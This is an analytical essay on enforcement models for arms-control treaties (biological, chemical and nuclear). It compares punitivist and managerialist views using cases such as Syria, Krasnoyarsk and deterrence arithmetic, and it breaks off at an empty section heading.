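# Enforcement models for arms-control treaties and whether they can bind major powers

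## What treaty enforcement is, and what three weapons treaties provide

In arms-control treaties, states agree to limit or give up particular kinds of weapon. No authority stands above the parties to judge or punish a breach, so the response to a violation has to come from the other parties, an organisation they have created, or the United Nations Security Council. Lawyers and diplomats call that response enforcement. The term also covers threats that states make beforehand to prevent a violation, as well as help. A state that has fallen behind in destroying its weapons, for example, may get money and engineers instead of sanctions.

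Dorn and Scott observed in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* (2000) that most states keep most of their agreements most of the time. Revill, Borrie and colleagues compared treaties for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Compliance and Enforcement* (2019), and judged outright violations rare but deeply corrosive. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examined nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements for lessons that might apply to artificial intelligence, and identified the United States and China as the two leading AI powers. Both can veto Security Council decisions as permanent members, which makes the enforcement mechanisms that existing treaties rely on hard to apply to them.

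### Verification, findings and enforcement

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether parties are keeping a treaty. A finding of noncompliance is a decision, by a body with the authority to make it, that a party has broken an obligation, deliberately or not. Enforcement is what other parties do, or threaten to do, to prevent, end or respond to a breach. These tasks can overlap. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) points out that the same inspection can count as both compliance by a state and enforcement by an international body. The tasks are still distinct, and different people usually do them.

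Syria is an example, described in Nonproliferation eLearning's online course *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under pressure from Russia and the United States, after a severe chemical attack at Ghouta. Reports of further attacks followed, and a fact-finding mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's implementing body, investigated whether chemical weapons had been used. By March 2025 it had looked into 74 alleged attacks and confirmed 20. A separate OPCW team investigated who was responsible and named the Syrian government in five cases. Both teams' work was verification. A majority of the member states then made the finding, treating these results as proof that Syria had broken the convention. As enforcement, they suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation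 and recommended restrictions on trade with it in certain chemicals.

Any of these steps can happen without the others. In the mid-1980s, UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, in breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but the attacks continued. The Protocol had no compliance provisions, and the major powers were arming Iraq at the time. In 1981, by contrast, Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor without an international finding against Iraq. Dorn and Scott noted that Israel's doubts about Iraq proved well founded but that the bombing remains legally questionable.

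Outsiders tend to overlook one step in enforcement, the finding of noncompliance. Governments that break disarmament treaties almost never admit it. While North Korea was turning away nuclear inspectors, it kept making excuses and maintained that it was in full compliance. Somebody therefore has to rule on the excuse, and a ruling from an impartial body carries more weight than an accusation from an unfriendly state. But even in treaties with professional inspectors, the inspectors only supply the facts, and governments make the political decision about whether those facts amount to noncompliance.

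### Three models of enforcement

There are three main views of what ought to come next:

- On the **punitivist model**, treaties should prescribe penalties that make violation unprofitable.
- On the **managerialist model**, most noncompliance comes from ambiguity, incapacity or changed circumstances, and the best answer to it is consultation and help.
- On the **transformationalist model**, broad and undemanding treaties gradually change what their members want, and coercion hinders this.

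The managerialist and transformationalist labels come from a debate among international lawyers and political scientists in the 1990s. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the managerial case in a 1993 article, "On Compliance", and then in a book, *The New Sovereignty*. George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom examined the "transformational model" in a 2000 article subtitled "Triumph of Hope or Experience?" "Punitivist" is a newer term for a much older idea. Robert Hughes, an arms-control specialist at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, introduced it in a *Nonproliferation Review* article comparing responses to noncompliance under the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties.

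These are views about what treaties should contain and how parties should behave, and actual treaties mix them. Dunworth described enforcement as a continuum, from technical and legal assistance at the soft end, through public naming and shaming, to suspended privileges and sanctions at the hard end. The three treaties that ban or restrict biological, chemical and nuclear weapons cover very different parts of this continuum.

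### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Article I commits its 189 parties never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The treaty has fifteen articles, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) summarizes most of them in a line each in its guide, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Two of the articles deal with suspected violators.

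Article V commits parties to consult one another and cooperate, in pairs or all together, in solving any problem that arises over the treaty's aims or application. Under Article VI, a party that believes another has broken the treaty may ask the Security Council to investigate, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Article VII commits parties to assist any party that a violation has exposed to danger. The treaty has no other enforcement provisions, and none of these penalizes a violator.

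The BWC also has no inspectorate or counterpart to the OPCW, only an Implementation Support Unit with five core staff, which the parties created in 2006. The unit handles administration and helps states exchange voluntary declarations known as confidence-building measures. Its mandate needs regular renewal, and the present one runs to 2027. In 2000, Dorn and Scott still expected an Organisation for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons modelled on the OPCW, but it was never created.

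A state that suspects a neighbour of a violation has to build its case from its own intelligence and take it to the Security Council, where a single permanent member can block an investigation before the question of punishment arises. Any UN member can bypass the Council by requesting an inquiry through the Secretary-General's Mechanism, a standing arrangement for investigating alleged attacks with chemical or biological weapons. But the mechanism covers only alleged use, so it can't be used to investigate a secret programme whose weapons have never been used.

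*Governing dual-use technologies* argues that the lack of a verification protocol permitted noncompliance and undermined efforts to strengthen the treaty. That seems right but incomplete. An inspectorate would have improved the evidence, but the parties would still have had no agreed penalty for violations.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, is the most elaborate of the three. All its parties belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Technical Secretariat carries out inspections. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council handles compliance questions, and its Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote, makes the most important decisions.

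Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the treaty's milder enforcement measures. Parties with doubts about another's conduct should, whenever possible, first try to settle them by exchanging information and consulting. They can also ask the Executive Council to seek a clarification on their behalf. Whether or not these steps have been tried, any party may demand a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors go at short notice to a site on another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only within twelve hours and by a vote of three-quarters of its members. In most international bodies, by contrast, the accuser needs a majority before the body can act. Governments have nonetheless been reluctant to use such powers, and Revill and colleagues list investigations and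 special inspections among the underused tools of weapons treaties.

Article XII, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, is the hard end, and it works as a ladder:

1. The Executive Council asks the state to put matters right by a set date.
2. If the state fails to do so, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend its rights and privileges under the treaty until it takes the necessary action.
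3. Where prohibited activities may do serious damage to the treaty's object and purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, which can include sanctions, to the member states.
4. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The second step is to suspend a violator's rights. Dorn and Scott listed rights that a suspension might cover, including voting, having nationals appointed to the OPCW, receiving its information, trading freely in chemicals, calling for challenge inspections, and keeping unwelcome individuals off inspection teams. A suspension can't remove membership, which the treaty guarantees to any state that remains a party, so a violator stays bound by the obligations it has broken. Because the suspension ends when the state corrects its conduct, it resembles a managerialist's tool about as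 much as a punitivist's penalty. At the third step, the Conference can only recommend measures, and each government decides for itself whether to stop trading.

No state has a veto in either the Council or the Conference. During the negotiations, the United States resisted the idea of members voting on whether a party was complying, and afterwards maintained that the final judgement lay with each state. The treaty nonetheless directs the Conference to review compliance, and in the Syrian case the members decided by majority.

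### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and divides its parties into two classes. It recognised five states as having nuclear weapons, while almost all the others joined as non-nuclear-weapon states and promised never to make them (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023). The five are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council.

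Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. It places no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states. Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but nobody inspects whether they do. The Marshall Islands tried to enforce that obligation by suing all nine nuclear-armed states in the International Court of Justice. Of the nine, only the United Kingdom was both an NPT party and subject to the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court declined to hear that case too, finding that no dispute had existed between the two countries when the claim was filed.

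The NPT has no penalty clause. Its enforcement provisions are in the Statute of the IAEA, which predates the treaty. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds noncompliance, it must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and must report the case to the agency's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also cut off or suspend assistance, demand the return of nuclear materials, and suspend the state's privileges and rights of membership. It found Iraq in noncompliance in 1991 and North Korea in 1993.

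These penalties withdraw what the agency provides. They put pressure on a country that wants help with a civilian reactor programme, but have almost no effect on one that has its own fuel and engineers and strongly wants a bomb.

| | BWC | CWC | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | The parties; the Security Council, if it agrees to investigate | OPCW inspectors | IAEA inspectors, in non-nuclear-weapon states |
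| Who makes a finding | No treaty body | Executive Council and Conference | IAEA Board of Governors |
| Penalties short of the UN | None | Suspension of rights; recommended collective measures | Loss of assistance, materials and IAEA membership rights |
| Route to the Security Council | Complaint by any party | Referral by the Conference, or by the Executive Council if urgent | Report by the Board |
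| Can a veto stop the fact-finding? | Yes, except an inquiry into alleged use | No | No |

### The Security Council and the veto

All three routes end at the Security Council because only the Council can compel states to act. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council may determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and may then order sanctions or authorise military force. Its orders bind every UN member, including states outside the treaty in question. In Dunworth's reading, the Council would probably have authority over any noncompliance grave enough to threaten international peace, even if the treaty gives it no role. The Council used these powers to disarm Iraq in the 1990s and to impose sanctions on North Korea.

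The UN Security Council has fifteen members. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is working on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, so a permanent member may vote on its own case under Chapter VII.

In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW team that had attributed four chemical attacks to the Syrian government, Russia's ally. OPCW members bypassed the veto the next year by voting to set up their own attribution team. States cannot bypass a veto of Chapter VII sanctions this way, because only the Security Council can order them.

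In *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, Acton (2009) called enforcement the main weakness of the nuclear regime and attributed this to the difficulty of building consensus in the Security Council. Roberts (2001) argued that the major powers' capacity to enforce arms control was becoming an essential condition of their special status in the UN. The system relies on the permanent members as enforcers, and it has no ready means of responding when the violator is one of them or a state that one of them protects. Hughes concluded that such states are in effect beyond punishment.

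States can also act outside both the treaty and the Council. The United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions on Iran over its nuclear activities. General international law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to another state's breach. In the standard example, from aviation, the United States barred French aircraft from landing after what it saw as a French breach of an air-services agreement, and a tribunal upheld the ban. How far the right extends to arms control is unsettled, since the law forbids reprisals that breach humanitarian obligations, and a state could hardly respond to a gas attack by using gas itself. A wronged party may also leave the treaty, as the United States did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, but this frees the violator from its obligations too.

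### Four questions for any case

Treaties this different produce episodes that are hard to compare. Four questions put them on a common footing.

1. **Did a body with authority formally find a violation?** An accusation by a rival government does not count.
2. **Did the treaty's own penalty follow?** For the BWC there is none, so the nearest equivalent is whether anyone used Articles V and VI.
3. **Did costs follow from outside the treaty?** These include Security Council measures, sanctions by individual states, military action and the loss of the agreement itself.
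4. **Did the conduct change?**

The last question is the hardest to answer fairly, because a state's conduct can change for reasons unrelated to any penalty. Syria lost some of its rights in the OPCW, and at the end of 2024 inspectors were still reporting that its declarations were incomplete and inaccurate. After Bashar al-Assad fell, a new Syrian government announced in 2025 that it would eliminate what remained of the chemical programme.

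## The punitivist case that penalties deter violations

Syria's conduct would not surprise a punitivist. The rights it lost in the OPCW mattered little to a government that was fighting a civil war and valued chemical weapons highly. Punitivists want penalties that governments fear so much that the parties seldom have to carry them out.

### What follows detection

The classic statement of the problem comes from Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He was writing during a debate over a nuclear test ban that focused mostly on how to detect secret tests. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless it also feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He wrote in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?",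 that a government planning a violation will consider whether it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the other side's reaction.

Iklé was pessimistic about most of the possible reactions to a violation, as Roberts recounts in a review of the article forty years later. He argued that world opinion has little lasting force because the public soon forgets a violation. Political and economic sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured state might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. International organisations could help keep up the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. Iklé concluded that sanctions would achieve little without military measures behind them, and he distinguished measures that restore the military balance from measures that punish.

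Restorative measures put the injured state back in the military position it would have had without the treaty. If a rival secretly resumes nuclear testing, for instance, the injured state resumes testing too. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent and summed up the violator's view of the bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A violator that escapes detection gets ahead, and one that is caught ends up roughly where it would have been anyway.

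Punitive measures go further. The injured state takes the violation as proof of hostile intent, gives up on negotiated restraint, and builds up its forces until the violator is worse off than if it had never cheated. This gives the violator something to lose, but the punisher must pay for the build-up and risk a faster arms race. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice" and thought that states could deter violations only by showing beforehand that they would make it.

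For some weapons, restoration is not an option. Roberts points out that the United States gave up its biological arsenal in 1969 and was not going to rebuild it in response to Russia's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Any penalty for that kind of violation has to take a different form.

### Which agreements need penalties

Political scientists later expressed this reasoning in game theory. They don't call themselves punitivists, and their definition of enforcement includes penalties that a treaty doesn't specify. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) includes anything that lowers the net benefit a state expects from a violation, such as ad hoc sanctions, a cancelled loan or exclusion from an unrelated agreement.

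Many agreements need no enforcement. Downs's examples are rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and giving notice of nuclear accidents. Game theorists call these coordination problems. States may disagree over which rule to adopt, but once they have adopted one, a state that breaks it only harms itself, like a driver who switches to the other side of the road. The main exception is a state that has grown more powerful and breaks the rule to force a renegotiation.

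Suppose two rivals agree to cap their missiles. Each prefers mutual compliance to an arms race, which would cost both money and leave neither safer. But each would most like to cheat while the other complies, and each is better off cheating whatever the other does. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and two states that faced it only once would both cheat. *The Limits of Leviathan* (2006), a book by the legal scholars Robert Scott and Paul Stephan, finds the same structure across much of international law, from investment agreements to the laws of war.

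Treaties last for years, though, so a state that cheats this year can expect a response next year. The simplest strategy for responding is tit-for-tat, in which a state starts by cooperating and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. Cheating against this strategy brings a gain in one round but a loss of cooperation in later ones, and the loss may be larger than the gain.

Restoration deserves more credit than Iklé gave it, because if both sides value the cap, a return to unrestrained competition hurts the violator too, even if neither side gains an advantage. His argument still holds for a state that cares little whether the treaty survives, and such a state is presumably the most likely to cheat.

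### How large a penalty has to be

Let G be the one-time gain from a violation, L the violator's loss in each period of punishment, and n the number of periods that the punishment lasts. Governments give less weight to distant losses than to immediate ones, and a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, captures this. A loss of L next year counts as δL today, a loss of L the year after counts as δ²L, and so on. Adding up the n periods gives the condition for deterrence:

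G ≤ L · δ(1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%, two periods of punishment deter violations that gain up to about 1.85L. Each further period adds less, and even permanent punishment deters only violations that gain up to 19L. A government with a shorter horizon is harder to deter. If δ is 0.8, perhaps because its leaders doubt they will be in office for long, permanent punishment deters only violations that gain up to 4L.

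The calculation so far assumes that punishment is certain, but a violator may escape detection, or other states may detect the violation and do nothing. The right-hand side therefore needs multiplying by p, the probability that other states both detect the violation and punish it. A 1989 report, *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, similarly based its analysis of inspections on the probability of detection and the value the evader places on evasion. The table gives the largest gain a threat can deter, in multiples of L, with δ at 0.95.

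| Length of punishment | Punishment certain | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 2 periods | 1.85 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 10 periods | 7.62 | 3.81 | 0.76 |
| 20 periods | 12.19 | 6.09 | 1.22 |
| Endless | 19.00 | 9.50 | 1.90 |

If a violation is worth 10 to a state that would lose 1 in each year of punishment, fifteen years of certain punishment would deter it. If the chance of punishment drops to 50%, even permanent punishment would have an expected discounted loss of only 9.5, so no punishment is long enough to deter the violation. Halving the yearly loss, L, has the same effect.

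These numbers are illustrative. No government could confidently estimate G or L for a nuclear weapon, and the formula treats the gain as a one-time benefit, whereas a bomb keeps protecting its owner and may deter the states that meant to punish it. The condition is still useful for finding weak points in real treaties. The IAEA's penalties are a small L for a state with its own fuel and engineers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which keeps p small. When a permanent member can veto its own punishment, p is zero for punishment by the Security Council, and no increase in L can compensate for that.

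The condition also does not require the penalty to be fair. The penalty must at least offset the violator's gain, which may be more or less than the harm to the victim. It does not have to resemble the offence. In Downs's example, a state that catches a treaty partner overfishing could invoke a fine, withdraw some of its diplomats or halt talks on another subject instead of overfishing in return.

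### Deeper treaties and stronger penalties

The gain from cheating depends on how much a treaty requires. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this a treaty's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Analysts cannot observe that alternative, so they estimate it from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend beforehand.

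An important-looking treaty can be shallow. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. SALT II cut the number of launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Neither side gave up much of what it had planned, so neither had much to gain by cheating.

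Downs and colleagues used a model of a trade agreement to show that deeper agreements need more punishment to sustain them. Two states start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut, but each is tempted to keep protecting its own industries while its exporters enjoy the other's lower tariff. If either cheats, both return to high tariffs for a set time. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to hold. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%.

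The ceiling exists because, with each further cut, the temptation to cheat (G in the deterrence condition) grows faster than the benefits of the treaty (L). The only punishment in the model is a return to the old tariffs, which is restoration in Iklé's sense, so a treaty beyond the ceiling would need a penalty from outside the agreement. The 37.19% figure depends on the model's assumptions about what the two governments want and does not apply to missiles or laboratories. Punitivists rely on the general pattern that a threat adequate for a modest treaty fails for an ambitious one.

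If governments reason this way too, their deeper treaties should have stronger enforcement provisions. Downs and two co-authors tested this on fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The researchers scored every agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two.

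That correlation is strong, but it supports less than a punitivist would like. Downs himself called the depth scores crude. They include all the change in behaviour since states signed a treaty, even change that would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues had earlier cited research which found that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals largely wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. All fifty agreements also come from one field, where cheating saves money rather than gaining a military advantage. And the correlation reflects only what governments chose to put in their treaties. They may attach penalties to demanding agreements because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that penalties work.

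A better test would compare demanding treaties that differ only in whether they have penalties. Downs acknowledged that this is hardly possible on any scale, because states usually attach penalties to their demanding treaties. The few exceptions he found support his side. Eleven international fisheries commissions issued ambitious rules with weak enforcement, and states widely ignored them. Rich countries could have afforded to monitor their own fleets, but saw little reason to restrain them when other countries' fleets were likely to break the rules.

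World trade rules had a similar history. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing side in a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and the United States, Japan and Canada all kept restrictions that broke the rules. When governments agreed on much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s and created the World Trade Organization, they removed this veto and made authorisation to retaliate automatic. Downs concluded from the negotiating history that governments would not have reached an agreement without these changes.

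From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. But the new rule was also much easier to check, so we cannot separate the effect of the larger penalty (L) from the effect of better detection (p).

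More recent research also supports the punitivist case. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, summarising work by Hoffman and colleagues, reports that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their aims, and that an enforcement mechanism is the main thing negotiators could add to improve them. However, Hoffman and colleagues also attributed the success of effective treaties to socialisation and shared norms, which is closer to what a transformationalist would expect.

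### Why rare punishment proves little

Critics of the punitivist model point out that international bodies hardly ever punish anyone. Downs answers that successful deterrence leaves nothing to punish. Sanctions would be rare whether penalties were irrelevant or frightening enough to make everyone comply, so their rarity doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Downs made the same point about disputes that governments settle informally. A defendant accepts a plea bargain knowing that the alternative is a trial, and a state may likewise give way in private because a formal ruling would otherwise follow. Informal settlements may also involve the least serious violations. High compliance rates are also hard to interpret, because states tend to sign treaties they expect to keep easily.

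This reply defends the punitivist model but adds no evidence for it. Taken too far, it would make the model impossible to refute, because both punishment and its absence would count as support. Downs admitted that the theory was hard to test and asked readers to treat his data with scepticism. The cases that can count against the model are deliberate violations that other states detected and then left unpunished, or punished without effect, because the threat visibly failed in them.

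### False alarms and the cost of punishing

Evidence of a violation is often uncertain, so a state that retaliates at every suspicious sign will sometimes punish a rival that has done nothing wrong. The rival then retaliates, and the treaty may collapse although nobody broke it. Tit-for-tat is prone to this kind of spiral. To prevent it, Downs prefers to make the penalty heavier and demand more evidence before imposing it, with a higher threshold, or trigger, where information is poorer.

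A high trigger lets small violations pass, and because it makes punishment less likely, the penalty must be larger to deter. It is also politically awkward, because leaders who wait for better evidence seem to be ignoring cheats. Downs expected some leaders to retaliate too readily for this reason, causing cooperation to break down more often than necessary.

A formal procedure for judging violations reduces the problem. Without one, states with different information reach different conclusions about what happened and how severe the response should be. Roberts gives the example of the Yellow Rain allegations in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to make its case, and many friendly governments came to distrust American evidence. Roberts suspected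 that this distrust was sometimes convenient, because arguing about the evidence is easier than joining in a punishment.

The more serious difficulty is that a state decides whether to punish only after deterrence has failed, when carrying out the threat may look like a pure loss. A violator that foresees this will not take the threat seriously. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, is an example. Downs and colleagues cite historians who regard it as the most ambitious arms-control agreement ever made and also the one with the most compliance problems. The United States missed most of Japan's violations. American officials knew about or suspected some of the others, but domestic politics held back an effective response.

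Writing the penalty into the treaty is a partial answer, because it lets a government show its rivals and its own public how committed it is. Downs thought a company worried about foreign competitors would find a formal procedure with a strong penalty far more convincing than a general promise of reciprocity.

But governments know that they may one day be the violator, so they have a reason to keep penalties low. Downs and colleagues explain the GATT's weakness this way. Political leaders wanted free trade most of the time, but expected to need to protect some domestic industry in a bad recession. They therefore settled on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when it mattered most. By the same reasoning, a major power that thinks it may want to escape an arms-control limit has good reason to resist a heavy penalty for breaking it, and it usually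 has the bargaining power to get its way.

### Free riders and outside coercion

In a treaty with many members, each would prefer that another member punish violators. Downs notes that the incentive to punish falls as membership grows. Weapons treaties also face the difficulty that a violation threatens some members far more than others. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

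Linking the treaty to something else the violator wants can help deter violations. States can't easily exclude a violator from the benefits of cleaner air or fewer nuclear powers, but they can refuse to trade with it. A treaty between only two powers has no free riders, because there is only one injured party, which has to bear the whole burden of responding.

Outside coercion may also do harm, even when it is accurate and takes few resources. Studies of private contracts provide some evidence that people do less to uphold a bargain when someone else can enforce it. Scott and Stephan extend this finding to states in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*. They argue that in a fair number of international agreements, enforcement by the parties and coercion by third parties undermine each other, and that the best design for those agreements would limit or exclude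 coercion. They do not reject coercion in general, and they think the right arrangement depends on an agreement's purpose and setting.

The evidence here comes from individuals. Scott and Stephan accept that states make decisions differently, but think the comparison is still worth making. By coercion they mean enforcement by arbitrators, international courts and domestic authorities, and they don't include retaliation by the injured state. Downs doubted that tit-for-tat counts as coercion, since a state that follows it is only refusing to cooperate with a partner that has stopped cooperating. The objection therefore applies mainly to treaties with an outside enforcer, and much less to agreements that two rivals can only enforce against each other.

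## The managerialist case that most violations are problems to be solved

A penalty can deter only a government that is weighing whether to break a treaty. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that most governments that fall short of their obligations never decided to do so. Both had worked in government, Abram Chayes as legal adviser to the US State Department and Antonia Handler Chayes as under secretary of the Air Force. They thought that treaties depend mainly on consultation, reporting and technical help, and that scholars who concentrated on sanctions had overlooked these.

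### Why states usually comply

Chayes and Chayes assumed, without claiming to have proved it, that states generally tend to keep their treaties. Lawyers often repeat that almost all states keep almost all their obligations almost all the time, but nobody has produced statistics to support this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A researcher would have to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The rival claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes chose the assumption they thought more useful for improving compliance, and gave three reasons for finding it plausible.

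Compliance saves effort because governments have limited time for analysis and do not recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty each month. Once a treaty is in force, ministries build it into their routines, and an official who wants to break it has to win over colleagues who would otherwise follow the rule.

Treaties also tend to reflect the interests of the states that sign them. No state has to join, and negotiating gives each one time to work out what it wants. Before American arms-control talks, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and several other agencies bargain over the US position, and some of those officials may later have to carry out the agreement. If violations of a treaty become common, managerialists therefore suspect that it was badly negotiated before they suspect bad faith.

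Finally, governments feel some obligation to keep their word. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have brought a limited American response, but the same system built in breach of the treaty would have brought broad hostility and spoiled relations for a long time. A punitivist could accept all of this, since general hostility is a heavy penalty. The example shows that a legal commitment makes the consequences of cheating worse, but not whether governments comply from a sense of obligation or from fear of those consequences.

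In *The New Sovereignty*, Chayes and Chayes (1995) argued that the main pressure on states to comply is their need to remain members in good standing of the organisations through which governments run their common affairs. That pressure is presumably weaker on a major power, because the other members can hardly do without it.

### Three causes of noncompliance

Chayes and Chayes accepted that governments sometimes cheat on purpose, and that some sign human-rights treaties with no intention of keeping them, but they thought this was uncommon. The political scientist Robert Keohane had surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which there was a serious question of whether to comply with an inconvenient commitment. His survey covered only one country, though, and the count depends on which cases a scholar finds interesting.

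They traced most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, limited capacity or the slowness of social and economic change. As lawyers, they treated these as defences available to an accused state that has acted in good faith. If the other parties accept the defence, strictly speaking no violation has occurred.

Ambiguity arises because negotiators cannot foresee every case and often cover disagreements with wording that each side can read its own way. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fills two or three pages, while the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is the size of a telephone book. Greater detail helps only up to a point, because a long list of prohibitions lets a state argue that anything missing from it is allowed. The SALT I agreement of 1972 banned deliberate concealment that would hinder verification, yet the United States put opaque shelters over its missile silos while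 working on them. The two governments dealt with the problem by specifically banning such shelters in SALT II.

Capacity matters most when a treaty requires a state to do something. Any state can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but destroying missiles takes engineers and money, which many of the Soviet Union's successor states seemed likely to lack. Rich states' capacity is limited too. Inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found that its nuclear programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite both governments' export controls. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption four years after signing. Experts appointed by the parties found that most of the others were developing countries that could not compile the data without help.

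A treaty may require changes that take years. START, for example, allowed seven years for its reductions, in three phases. A government that is making steady progress can look like a violator if it is judged partway through. Managerialists would start from that possibility when a state misses a deadline for destroying its chemical weapons.

### How a case moves through the process

Each cause has a matching remedy. Better procedures for settling disputes deal with ambiguity, and technical and financial help deals with incapacity. Transparency, meaning open information about what each party is doing, brings national policies into line with the treaty over time. In practice a case would go roughly as follows:

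1. Another party, or the treaty's own staff, notices suspicious conduct and asks for an explanation.
2. If the accused government replies that the text permits its conduct, the parties argue over the meaning, and may agree on an interpretation or submit the question to a tribunal.
3. If it replies that it cannot comply, or needs longer, the others offer experts, money or a new timetable.
4. Reports and inspections show whether the conduct then changes.
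5. A government that has used up its plausible excuses must either comply or openly defy the treaty.

Chayes and Chayes call this "jawboning". It is meant to separate the many excusable failures from the few wilful ones. They thought open defiance was "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state".

The main example in the managerialist case is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about it for years, sometimes at the highest level, until the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty stayed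 in force throughout the dispute, and the United States never seriously considered leaving it.

The outcome is impressive because nobody could have forced the Soviet Union to comply. But the United States had also linked the radar to progress on future arms agreements, so the Soviet government stood to lose something by holding out. The case is also awkward for managerialists because some observers thought earlier American silence had encouraged the choice of Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union had already built radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably too far, and the United States had not reacted. A managerialist could reply that American officials should have raised the matter sooner.

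Managerialists do not expect perfect compliance. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to American highways, where police tolerate an average speed perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit. The US government listed Soviet violations every year but did not try to leave the treaties, because none of the violations threatened the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences. The acceptable level of compliance is a political judgement, and parties become stricter when a violation could cause the whole treaty to collapse.

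### Why managerialists distrust sanctions

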